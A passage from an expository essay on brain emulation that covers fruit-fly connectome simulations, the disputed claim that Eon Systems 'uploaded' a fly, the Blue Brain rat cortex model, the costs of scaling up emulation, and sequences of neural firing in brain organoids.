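The model leaves out the neurons' shapes, their peptides and the direct electrical junctions between them. Its neurons never fire without input. The researchers took its electrical constants from earlier work and adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse. They set it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

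Because the researchers tuned the model to make sugar activate MN9, that result isn't a prediction. But the tuning can't explain which neurons carry the signal. With the real connectome, sugar activated MN9 in every simulation, but when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, it did so in only 1 of 100. The Lego robot experiment lacked this comparison.

They then checked the model's predictions against experiments on living flies, many of which used light to switch chosen neurons on or off:

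| Prediction about feeding | Correct |
|---|---|
| Which cell types known to take part in feeding respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Which of those can extend the proboscis on their own | 8 of 10 |
| Which of the ones needed for the response to sugar are needed | 3 of 5 |
| Whether silencing a cell type weakens the response to water | 9 of 11 |
| Whether activating a cell type extends the proboscis, in a screen of the feeding region | 101 of 106 |

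Some of the model's predictions were new. Biologists had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, not enough to stop a response to strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both results.

Grooming was a more independent test, because the researchers hadn't tuned the model on it. When they activated 147 touch-sensitive antennal neurons in the model, the neurons that responded included members of all the main cell types that earlier experiments had linked to antennal grooming. The model also predicted that one group of touch neurons would strongly activate a grooming neuron called aBN1 and that a second group would not. Recordings from flies matched both predictions. Someone looking only at the direct connections would probably have got this wrong, since the two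 groups have 103 and 78 synapses onto aBN1. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, which may explain the difference, but nobody had yet tested this in a fly.

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 percent were right. This figure slightly overstates the model's skill, because most of the predictions come from the screen of 106 cell types, 92 of which had no effect on the proboscis. Always predicting no effect would have been right for 87 percent of the cell types in the screen. Without the screen, the figure is 84 percent. The model's positive predictions are a better measure of how well it did on the screen. It predicted that 11 cell types could extend the proboscis, and 10 of them could, while a random choice of 11 would have included one or two. It missed four others that could.

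The model makes mistakes because it leaves out neurons' baseline activity and the effects of peptides. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in flies but not in the model. Phantom seems to inhibit a second inhibitory neuron, which would allow the cells that neuron suppresses to fire. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also fails on a neuron called Usnea, which probably works by releasing peptides.

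The connectome didn't supply all the biology the model needed, either. Glutamate excites neurons in a human brain but often inhibits them in a fly, which the researchers knew from other experiments. When they treated it as excitatory in the model, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the share of false alarms in the screen rose from 1 percent to 16 percent. Making every synapse 30 percent stronger or weaker lowered the overall accuracy only to 88 or 85 percent. So a model can be imprecise about some properties of a fly's brain but not others, and it took experiments to find out which.

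### Finding the missing numbers by training

Detecting motion is harder to model than a feeding reflex because it depends on timing. A neuron that responds to upward movement has to compare what one part of the eye sees now with what a neighbouring part saw a moment ago. This comparison depends on the speed of each neuron, which a wiring map doesn't show. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) trained a computer model to find the properties missing from the map.

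A fly's eye consists of several hundred repeated columns arranged in a hexagonal pattern. The researchers combined partial maps of a few columns into a standard wiring plan for 64 cell types and repeated it across 721 columns, which gave 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that cells of the same type have the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers: a speed and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength for each kind of connection between types. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million unknowns.

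They then showed the network film clips and used gradient descent to adjust the 734 numbers until a small additional network could read from its activity which way each part of the picture was moving. The training used no recordings from real neurons. They trained 50 models this way and compared the ten most accurate with measurements from 26 published studies.

Fly neurons in this system respond mainly to either increases or decreases in light, and biologists knew the preference of 32 of the cell types. The median prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the two families of neurons known for detecting motion, are sensitive to its direction and that the cells feeding into them are not.

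The researchers removed one ingredient at a time to find the source of this success. Models with the real wiring and random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the light preferences well, but they predicted direction poorly. Trained models given only a rough table of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. When the researchers kept the wiring but lumped the cell types together as excitatory, inhibitory or mixed, the predictions were no better than with random values. This supports the scaffolding argument, in which distinct cell types are part of what development supplies.

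The 50 models didn't all work the same way. In one group, a cell type called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in a real fly. In another it responded to downward motion, and in a third to neither. The groups were almost equally good at the task, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. So a model with the right wiring and the right task can still contain cells that respond to the opposite direction from the real ones. The correct group had the lowest error, but the margin is too small to rely on. One recording from a real T4c cell is enough to identify the correct group, and in these models that also determines how two of the cell types that feed into T4c behave.

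Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works because the fly's neurons have few of the connections they could have, which leaves fewer ways to do the task. They tested this on artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They treated one network as the brain and trained copies that had the same connections but weren't given their strengths. When the original had 10 percent of all possible connections, the activity of matching neurons in the copy and the original had a correlation of 0.85. With 80 percent of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38. When the researchers also gave the copies a rough estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however many connections the original had.

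### A fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 both fly models appeared in a video that spread widely on X. A virtual fly walks across sand, stops to clean its antennae and eats slices of banana. Michael Andregg, head of the start-up Eon Systems, wrote on 8 March that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly".

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which the company posted two days later, is much more careful. It calls the project an integration of existing parts. The brain is the model that Shiu and colleagues built, and Shiu himself now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, which other researchers made from an X-ray scan of a real fly and which has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software works through a loop:

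1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates which other neurons fire.
3. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain.
4. Controllers turn those commands into movements of the joints, which change what the fly senses next.

The brain model therefore influences when the fly feeds, grooms and turns, but not how it moves its legs. For leg movement, Eon Systems slightly modified existing walking controllers that had been trained with machine learning to imitate real flies. The company compares this to driving a car, where you can predict a lot about what the car will do from the positions of the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine.

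| What the virtual fly does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Begins to feed when it touches sugar | The connectome model, through MN9 |
| Begins to groom when virtual dust collects | The connectome model, through neurons that command antennal grooming |
| Turns and changes speed | The connectome model supplies the firing of a few neurons, and Eon chose by hand how much it affects movement |
| Moves its legs in a realistic way | Controllers trained to imitate flies |
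| Sees its surroundings | The trained visual model, which has little effect on behaviour so far |

A real fly has more than a thousand neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body, and they work in groups. Eon used a handful of them. When the virtual fly saw an object rushing towards it, escape neurons in the brain model activated, but the company hadn't yet connected them to the virtual body.

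Andregg's posts on X went further than the company's statement, claiming "91% behavior accuracy" and maintaining that this was a real uploaded animal. The Verge responded with an article headlined *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, whose writer had studied animal behaviour but couldn't work out what the figure meant. The figure matches the share of correct predictions in Shiu and colleagues' paper. If that is its source, it describes a brain model without a body, and most of the predictions concern whether a given cell type can move the proboscis, so it wouldn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

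Neuroscientists also objected to the lack of a scientific paper. According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal told The Verge that the statement wasn't enough to support the claims. Alexander Bates of Harvard, one of Shiu's co-authors on the 2024 paper, had expected a detailed account of the whole procedure. Carboncopies, which wants brain emulation to succeed, also warns of "Science by Press Release" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and asks the field to agree on definitions and ways to test an emulation.

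Repeating the demonstration with the brain model's connections shuffled would be a useful test. The legs would presumably keep stepping convincingly, since the controllers handle stepping. If the fly then failed to feed and groom at the right moments, the difference would show what the connectome contributes. Shiu and colleagues' shuffled simulations make that outcome likely for feeding, but Eon reports no such test for the virtual fly. The company does say its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

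The connectome Eon used does not include the nerve cord, roughly the equivalent of a spinal cord, where most of a fly's walking circuits lie. A later map, published by Google and the Janelia Research Campus in September 2026, covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the cord. *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (Gil, 2026) reports that this map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and that within days people apparently had it playing video games.

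Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined these demonstrations and found that most of those with published code don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title plays a game of slicing blocks in time to music. The fly's maker acknowledged that he had trained it heavily on a single track, that it couldn't play others, and that it made little use of what it saw. If enough software is trained around a connectome, the software can produce the behavior and the connectome may contribute little.

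### What copying avoids and what it leaves out

The fly's modellers didn't need to know how a fly grows, because development had already placed and connected the neurons, and microscopy had recorded the result. They didn't simulate gradients of guidance molecules, and they needed the fly's sequenced genome only to work out, from gene activity, whether some connections excite or inhibit. This is a gap in the scaffolding argument, at least for small circuits and short stretches of time.

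Copying a brain's wiring captures it at one moment but leaves out the mechanisms that would later restructure it. A living fly learns to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock. In the model of Shiu and colleagues, connections never change strength, and none are added or removed, so the simulated fly would respond to the smell the same way every time. A general learning rule would be fairly easy to add, but a real brain's rules differ between cell types and ages, and a map of connections doesn't contain them.

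Hormones and other signals that spread through the body are also missing. Hunger makes a fly's sugar-sensing neurons more responsive, and thirst affects the ones that detect water. Eon Systems says hunger, arousal, mating and recent experience are among the influences on a fly's reactions that its model mostly lacks. The virtual fly has no stomach, so nothing in the brain model reduces its response to bananas as it eats.

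Whether these omissions matter depends on what the model is for. The feeding circuit can fairly be called a rough emulation, because silencing a neuron in the model usually has the same effect as silencing it in a fly. The virtual fly's walk is a functional imitation. A simulated animal can therefore be an emulation in some respects and an imitation in others, and calling it "uploaded" obscures the difference.

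Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They suggest finding out by measuring activity, wiring and molecules together in each of a set of small animals. Researchers now nearly always record the activity of one animal and map the wiring of another.

### Inferring a neuron's behaviour from its molecules

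A dead brain contains more information than its wiring. The strength of a synapse depends largely on the type, number and arrangement of its receptor molecules, and newer microscopes can show some of this. Expansion microscopy, for example, swells the tissue so that fine details become large enough to see with ordinary light, and it can label particular proteins at the same time.

In March 2026, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, including Shiu, proposed using such images to fill in what connectomes lack in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*. They want to train a program to estimate how a synapse or a piece of a neuron behaves electrically from a detailed image of it with its molecules labelled. They call this a compiler, after the programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. It would give a range of likely values instead of a single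 one, because synapses that look alike can behave differently.

To train it, researchers would need to measure a piece of living tissue, interfere with it using drugs or light, measure it again, then preserve and image the same piece, and repeat this for hundreds of kinds of synapse and cell. No standard collection of such paired measurements and images exists, and Kording and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle. They compare the problem with protein folding, where AlphaFold succeeded partly because biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures it could learn from.

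The compiler would estimate each part's properties from the part itself, so the builder wouldn't have to guess what a circuit is for, as the method that Lappalainen and colleagues used requires. With their method, a circuit trained to detect motion may end up with the wrong properties for anything else it does. Once trained, the compiler could also work on brains that nobody had recorded from, which matters because imaging is getting cheaper much faster than recording is.

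If it worked, it would also reduce how much a builder has to understand. The builder would not need a theory of why a certain arrangement of receptors makes a strong synapse, just as engineers can train a language model without a theory of grammar. But somebody would still have to choose which molecules to label, because the compiler would have no data on an unlabelled protein, in the same way that an electron microscope does not show RID's peptides.

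Peptides and other diffusing signals remain hard to account for even with the right labels, because a preserved brain doesn't show what was circulating when the animal was hungry or frightened. The images could show which receptors a neuron has, and Kording and colleagues would vary the chemical conditions during training so that the program learned how each kind of cell responds. They suggest starting with the retina, because its inputs are light and its outputs are spikes, or with *C. elegans*, to test whether labelled molecules improve on predictions from the wiring alone. Their proposed tests include brief changes in a synapse's strength, but not the growth or loss of connections.

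## Simulating rodent cortex and the problem of scale

The fly's modellers started from a map of its connections. Nobody had such a map for any part of a mammal's brain when Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, so his team measured a sample of rat neurons and predicted how the rest would connect. The scaffolding argument holds that the human brain is so large that reproducing it without understanding its structure is implausible, not just difficult. Models of animals as small as a fly can't test that claim, but the team's work on rats is relevant to it.

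### Predicting the wiring of a piece of cortex

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a digital reconstruction of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's cortex, in the area that receives touch signals from the hind leg. The reconstruction has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The researchers had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of living tissue, but only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify them by shape, and the team made digital tracings of 1,009 of those. The researchers distinguished 55 types of neuron by shape and layer, or 207 when they also considered electrical behaviour.

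To get from this sample to a whole piece of tissue, they used a statistical procedure:

1. Make extra neurons by copying the traced ones and slightly changing the lengths and angles of their branches.
2. Put the right number of each type at random positions within its layer, choosing shapes that suit the position.
3. Find every place where an axon passes close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. There were about 638 million.
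4. Delete some of these contacts at random, then disconnect pairs of neurons that have too few contacts left, then disconnect more pairs at random until the result matches measurements from real tissue.

If an axon passes close to one neighbour in a single place and to another in ten, it will almost certainly end up unconnected to the first but may keep several synapses with the second. The procedure kept about 6 percent of all contacts. It imitates the result of development without simulating the process, and the team supplied much of the structure directly, including the layers, the cell types and their proportions.

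The team also had to predict how the synapses behave. The 55 types can form 1,941 kinds of connection in this tissue, and nobody had measured the strength of most of them. For the rest, the team had published strengths, but these made the simulated responses too weak. The team raised them until the responses were right, by a factor of about three for excitatory connections and two for inhibitory ones. For the unmeasured connections, it used averages for broad classes, such as connections from excitatory to inhibitory neurons. The paper's claim to reproduce experiments "without parameter tuning" refers to the later tests of the whole network.

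### What the simulated tissue did

When the team supplied a steady current to keep the neurons close to firing, the network produced bursts of activity about once a second, which began in layer 5 and spread to the other layers. Nobody had programmed the bursts, which depended on the concentration of calcium around the cells. Calcium affects how readily synapses release neurotransmitter. At 2 millimoles per litre, the usual level in experiments on brain slices, most of the tissue fired together. At around 1, closer to the level in a living brain, the neurons fired irregularly and mostly independently.

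The change happened because excitatory synapses are more sensitive to calcium than inhibitory ones. Lowering the calcium concentration from 2 to 1.3 mM shifted the balance between excitation and inhibition towards inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. The team then recorded from real slices at both concentrations and saw the same change. This is the best evidence for the model, because the team ran the simulation before making the recordings.

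| What the team checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Total number of synapses in the volume | 184 million predicted, 182 million estimated with an electron microscope |
| Strength of responses in ten kinds of connection not used to set the strengths | Correlation of 0.6 |
| Responses to moving one whisker | Similar timing, but too few neurons that reduce their firing |
| Neurons that fire with the crowd and neurons that fire independently | Both present, with somewhat too many of the first kind |
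| Switching between active and quiet states, as in a sleeping animal | Absent |

The close match in the first row is better evidence that the tissue has the right amount of dendrite than that the right neurons connect, because the prediction assumes a fixed number of synapses per length of dendrite.

To compare the model with living animals, Markram and colleagues kept its parameters fixed but chose calcium levels close to the point where its activity changes, typically 1.25 to 1.27. They quote 0.9 to 1.1 for living brains, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. In one test, they looked for groups of three neurons that fire repeatedly in a precise order, which other researchers had found in live animals. The pattern appeared at 1.25 but not at 1.0. Choosing the calcium level was therefore a kind of tuning, although a single setting accounted for several results.

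Brooks (2015), in *Lessons from a digital rat brain*, concludes that "you just have to build it to see it start to work," which is much like the simple-rules argument. This describes the bursts fairly. But he also mentions that the work took 82 scientists 20 years, and they spent much of that time measuring the parts.

### Whether a simulation can show which details matter

Critics of the Blue Brain Project objected that a simulation built without a theory can't show which of its details matter. Unlike the inventors of the lattice gas, Markram's team had no principle for deciding what to leave out, so they included whatever they could measure. The builders of such a model may not know why it works when it behaves correctly, or which of its thousands of assumptions is at fault when it doesn't.

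Markram and colleagues reply that models that omit this detail have failed to explain what it is for. They also argue that combining data from many experiments exposes mistakes in the data. For example, published counts of neurons in rat cortex were too low to account for the known number of synapses. The team counted again and found about 109,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, compared with earlier figures of 40,000 to 80,000.

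A simulation also lets researchers remove one part at a time. When the team silenced the inhibitory neurons that connect to other neurons' cell bodies, the network moved further towards firing in unison than when they silenced other inhibitory types. Researchers can therefore use a simulation to rank the details it contains, once they have chosen what to measure. The team measured synchrony, and nobody knows how much of the cortex's function in a rat depends on it. They also can't use the model to test what it lacks, including glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), direct electrical junctions, neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond) and lasting changes in synapses.

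*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, published in January 2026, describes a later version of the model, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The researchers tested how much of the wiring follows from the neurons' shapes and positions alone. These were enough to reproduce which cells one major class of inhibitory neuron targets, but they weren't enough for two other classes, so something else must guide those connections. The team could recognise this failure only because other researchers had measured what these neurons target.

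### How Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project ended

In 2009, Markram told audiences that a detailed model of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union adopted related goals in the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's direction and management, and in 2015 the project dissolved the small executive group that included Markram. It then put more effort into shared tools and data.

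The Human Brain Project became famous for its plan to simulate a human brain, but it ended in 2023 without a working simulation. It did produce other results that may well be worth having. Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion* lists over 3,000 publications, more than 160 digital tools and EBRAINS, an online research platform.

Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. By then it had a smaller aim, which its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes as a reference model of the whole mouse brain and the software to build more. The project now calls its mission complete because it developed "all the main algorithms" for building biologically faithful copies. Its *Press Resources* reports 70 million neurons modelled, about as many as a mouse has. That count doesn't show how closely the modelled neurons behave like real ones, and the project could have the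 algorithms without having a faithful copy. It largely succeeded as engineering by its later aim but failed by its 2009 aim, at least as much because of a shortage of data as a shortage of computing.

### A cubic millimetre mapped directly

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Blue Brain had lacked such a map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, which software found automatically. Before killing the mouse, the researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue for around two hours.

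Software that traces neurons through electron microscope images sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one. People have to correct these errors by hand, and Schons reports that a single complicated mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. The volume is about 0.2 percent of a mouse's brain, but at 40 hours each, correcting all 120,000 neurons in it would take about 2,400 working years. The consortium has therefore corrected only a small fraction of them.

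Simulations of mouse cortex have grown much faster than maps of its wiring. In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle modelled about 52,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex. In November 2025, the institute and Japanese collaborators reported simulating the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. No one has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the researchers had to infer the wiring between individual neurons.

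Even a large simulation of cortex lacks the input that its neurons would receive from the rest of the brain. In the Blue Brain reconstruction of 2015, only about a fifth of the synapses came from neurons inside the simulated volume. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* uses a 211,712-neuron piece of a later version, which also lacks outside input. The researchers replace the missing signals with random input to each neuron. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, worked out how much is needed to keep the neurons firing at low, realistic rates. But the random input doesn't carry the information that real signals from the rest of the brain would.

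### Three kinds of scale

How much a builder has to compute and measure depends on the standard the emulation must meet. Zanichelli and colleagues judge an emulation's faithfulness by how well its predictions match a real brain, and they call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons.

People who say that a brain is too big to copy may mean that no computer could run it, that nobody could measure it, or that it has too many unknown quantities to set correctly. These obstacles grow differently with brain size. The table shows some typical figures per neuron multiplied by the number of neurons in each animal.

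| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Computer memory, at 30 kilobytes per neuron | 4 gigabytes | 2 terabytes | 2,600 terabytes |
| Cost of a wiring map, at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Measurements per second to record every neuron, at 200 each | 28 million | 14 billion | 17 trillion |
| Unknown quantities, at 50,000 per neuron | 7 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4,300 trillion |

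These are rough figures, and the ones for mammals are probably too low, because mammals' neurons tend to be larger and have more synapses.

A model of a fly's brain that uses simple neurons can run on a gaming computer. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a mouse brain model would need about 20 GPUs (chips that do many calculations at once) and a human one about 20,000. Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan University in China has simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, mostly because the GPUs had to wait for data from one another.

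The team could run that simulation only because they simplified it. It had about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real brain, and they extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of Feng's head. When they converted its activity into a predicted scan, the prediction correlated moderately with his real scans, but a model with that many adjustable quantities could easily achieve this for the wrong reasons. The experiment shows that computers have almost reached the scale of the human brain, long before anybody knows what to simulate on them. The worm is a simpler example of this, since a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, far more than a worm has.

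The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. Schons puts it at about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, $214 for the fly and $100 for a larval zebrafish. Mouse neurons still cost about $1,000 each, mainly because people have to correct the maps by hand, but a tool that Google released in 2025 seems to speed up that work 84-fold. Schons now thinks a complete mouse map could take five years and cost $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At that price, a human map would still cost $120 billion. At ten cents per neuron, it would cost about as much as the largest scientific projects of the past. These forecasts come from someone who wants the field to grow, and they assume that new methods will work as well on a whole brain as on small samples.

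Recording neural activity is harder, since it requires a living animal. The best recordings with single-cell resolution cover about 80 percent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 50 percent in a worm, 2 percent in a mouse, 1 percent in a fly and practically none in a human. Even for the zebrafish, imaging is usually too slow to show individual spikes. The record for a mouse is about a million neurons sampled 20 times a second, roughly one seven-hundredth of the rate in the table. Schons thinks recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. Light doesn't reach deep into a mouse's brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

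**Unknown quantities.** More spending cannot solve this problem directly. A detailed model of one neuron can have 50,000 quantities to set, such as the number of each kind of ion channel in each part of the cell. The MICrONS recordings contain roughly 4 billion measurements from 75,000 neurons, about one for each unknown in a model of those neurons at this level of detail. But successive measurements of one neuron largely repeat each other, so many different settings would fit the recordings equally well, as happened on a smaller scale with the fly's visual system.

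Modellers can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming, as they did for the fly, that similar neurons share the same properties. Blue Brain filled in the short-term behaviour of most of its synapses from five general rules. Extending the model from 31,000 neurons to several million doesn't increase the number of cell types proportionally, so this obstacle may grow much more slowly than the table suggests. That depends on how much neurons of one type differ and whether those differences matter.

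### What size does to a copy

The Blue Brain results undermine the simplest version of the argument from scale. Markram and colleagues built 42 versions of their tissue, based on measurements from five animals and on an average of them. No two had the same wiring, yet all 42 changed from synchronous to irregular firing as calcium fell. An enormous number of arrangements therefore produce this behaviour, so the builders needed the right statistics rather than one particular arrangement. This result fits Kurzweil's view that the cortex repeats similar modules, at least for a property as general as synchrony. It also supports the scaffolding argument's other claim, because those statistics describe the cell types, layers and connections that development produces.

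Having many synapses also reduces the effect of random errors. If half of a simulated neuron's thousands of synapses are slightly too strong and the rest slightly too weak, the errors mostly cancel. But an error shared by every synapse of one kind remains, however many synapses there are. In the rat model, lowering calcium by about 0.15 millimoles sharply reduced how closely neurons fired together, because it affected whole classes of synapse at once. Some shared errors matter more than others, as with glutamate in the fly model. A builder who understands the parts poorly is likely to make shared errors, and copying more of the brain won't reveal them unless somebody compares the result with a living brain.

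Copying a particular animal is much harder. The versions based on the five rats changed their behaviour at calcium levels ranging from 1.23 to 1.31, and correcting for this made them respond more alike. But each version also had its own pattern of places where neurons best distinguished two nearby inputs, and these patterns seem to have come from chance differences in local wiring. Any of them would be acceptable in a model of a typical rat, but a copy of one particular rat would need that rat's actual connections, which no statistical rule can supply.

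Tracing errors then become a serious problem, because they accumulate along a neuron's length. Software that made one mistake per 100,000 sections, each 40 nanometres thick, would have about a 78 percent chance of tracing a one-millimetre axon, which crosses 25,000 sections, without a mistake. The chance would fall to about 8 percent for a one-centimetre axon. On a ten-centimetre axon, which is not unusual in a human brain, the software would make about 25 mistakes on average.

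E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is developing a way round this. Its researchers make each neuron produce a random combination of 20 proteins, which they can then read from any fragment of the cell, so a mistake in one section no longer affects the rest. If each protein is either present or absent, there are about a million combinations, which is plenty for a cubic millimetre. In a whole mouse brain, though, around 67 neurons would share each combination, and researchers would still need to know roughly where each fragment belongs. The method also requires genetic engineering before the animal dies, which rules it out for most people who might want a copy of their own brain.

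The brain also restructures itself slowly, which adds a difficulty that a better map can't remove. Blue Brain's synapses had no lasting plasticity, and experiments that would show how to add it take far longer than a brief recording. Zanichelli and colleagues find that, in every species, the longest recordings cover at most about a hundredth of the animal's life. Simulations are also too slow. At the speed of the Fudan run, simulating the four weeks in which a kitten's visual cortex is most sensitive would take more than nine years, and a builder who got a rule slightly wrong might not find out until near the end.

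## Brain tissue grown from stem cells

Living cells carry out the developmental program themselves, so nobody has to simulate it. A brain organoid is a small piece of brain-like tissue that organises itself from stem cells in a dish. To grow one, biologists choose a starting state, keep the cells fed and wait. Tal Sharf, who runs an organoid laboratory at the University of California, Santa Cruz, says in the university's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* that "we're trying to control the initial conditions" so that biology can do the rest.

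### From loose cells to brain regions

Madeline Lancaster, Jürgen Knoblich and colleagues in Vienna published the best-known method in 2013. They began with human pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Some came from embryos, and others were adult cells that biologists had returned to an embryo-like state. The method goes like this:

1. Separate the stem cells and put about 4,500 of them in a small well with a surface they can't stick to. They gather into a ball.
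2. On day 6, move the ball into a liquid that feeds the cells but leaves out the signals that would turn them into muscle, gut or other tissue. The outer cells become neuroectoderm, the layer of an embryo that forms the nervous system.
3. On day 11, place the ball in a droplet of Matrigel, a protein gel that resembles the material around cells in an embryo. The tissue swells into buds with fluid-filled cavities.
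4. On day 15, move the droplets to a flask that keeps the liquid moving, so that more oxygen and food reach the tissue, and add retinoic acid, which helps neurons mature.

In an embryo, neighbouring tissues also release proteins that mark the front, back, top and bottom of the future brain. Lancaster's team left these proteins out, but distinct regions still formed within about a month, arranged in no fixed order. The regions included patches of cerebral cortex and hindbrain, tissue like the hippocampus, and sometimes a piece of immature retina.

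In the cortical patches, stem cells divided next to a cavity and the new neurons moved outwards, as they do in a fetus. A 2026 review, *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells*, compares the architecture to that of a developing human brain in the first six months of pregnancy. According to *The Application of Human iPSCs in Neurological Diseases*, the organoids reached up to 4 millimetres across and lived for up to ten months, but their cortical layers were incomplete.

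The team also grew organoids from the cells of a patient with microcephaly, a condition that causes an unusually small brain. These organoids were smaller than normal ones because their stem cells turned into neurons too early, leaving too few stem cells to keep dividing. Mice with mutations in the same gene don't develop such small brains. Lancaster explains in *Non-model model organisms* that neural stem cells behave much the same way in all vertebrates, but in humans they produce over a thousand times as many neurons as in mice. The inherited fault had a similar effect in the dish and in the patient, which is good evidence that the tissue follows a human developmental program.

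Lancaster's team needed to know some embryology. Biologists had learned over decades that early embryonic cells tend to become nervous tissue unless signals direct them to become something else, which is why the second step works mainly by leaving those signals out. But the method doesn't specify neuron types, layers or connections.

### Neurons that fire in sequence

In adult animals, groups of neurons often fire one after another in a repeated order, within a fraction of a second. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, this order can match the order of places along a route. Sharf's laboratory asked whether neurons need any experience of the world to do this. An organoid suits this question because it has never had eyes, ears or skin.

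van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues published the results in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. An earlier version from January of that year, *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, gives the details. The researchers laid organoids on a chip with 26,400 recording sites, of which it can use 1,024 at once. The neurons fired in bursts that lasted a few hundred milliseconds, with up to several seconds of near silence between them. The researchers called a neuron part of the "backbone" if it fired at least twice in every burst, and then checked whether the backbone neurons kept the same order from one burst to the next.

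| Tissue | Samples | Neurons recorded | Backbone neurons | Repeated order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human organoids | 8 | 1,048 | 275 | Yes |
| Mouse organoids | 9 | 1,179 | 603 | Yes |
| Slices of young mouse cortex | 6, from 3 mice | 786 | 296 | Yes, but less regular |
| Mouse cortical neurons, separated and regrown in a flat layer | 8 | 1,048 | 277 | No |

(For the slices, the researchers relaxed the definition and required a neuron to fire twice in only 70 percent of bursts.)

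The firing of one backbone neuron in a human organoid had an average correlation of 0.98 across bursts, compared with 0.51 for an irregular neuron in the same organoid. Busy neurons might appear to fire in order by chance, so the researchers shuffled the spikes while preserving each neuron's firing rate and the tissue's total activity at each moment. The sequences were absent from the shuffled data. A drug that blocks excitatory synapses stopped the bursts. A drug that blocks the main inhibitory signal brought more neurons into the backbone and made their order more rigid, which suggests that inhibition keeps some of the timing flexible.

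The flat cultures are the most informative comparison. Their neurons came from mouse cortex and had the same genes as those in the slices. They also fired in bursts, but their activity peaked together in the middle of each burst instead of passing from cell to cell. The right genome was therefore not enough to produce an ordered sequence once separating the neurons had disrupted their original arrangement. The comparison isn't perfect, because the flat cultures also fired faster than the other tissues, and separating neurons changes more than their position.

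van der Molen and colleagues conclude that development, not experience, sets up the sequences. That is hard to dispute for the organoids. The mouse slices are weaker evidence, since one of them came from a 13-day-old animal and mice begin actively exploring with their whiskers at 10 to 12 days.

The result does not show that the genes specify each sequence directly. The main example was an eight-month-old organoid whose neurons had long been firing, which may have helped to arrange the circuits. Unlike the experiment on anaesthetised zebrafish, the organoid result doesn't rule out that possibility. Genes might specify only the types of cell, their rough arrangement and a tendency to fire without input, and the sequences could then emerge from the activity. That would be an emergent process within a structure supplied by growth, much like the sharpening of visual maps by retinal waves.

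A UC Santa Cruz press release goes further and describes the brain as preconfigured with instructions for understanding the world. In an adult rat, a firing sequence is useful because it corresponds to something, such as a path through a maze. Nobody has shown that an organoid's sequences correspond to anything. A brain may later attach such sequences to its experiences, as the press release also suggests, but an organoid never has those experiences.

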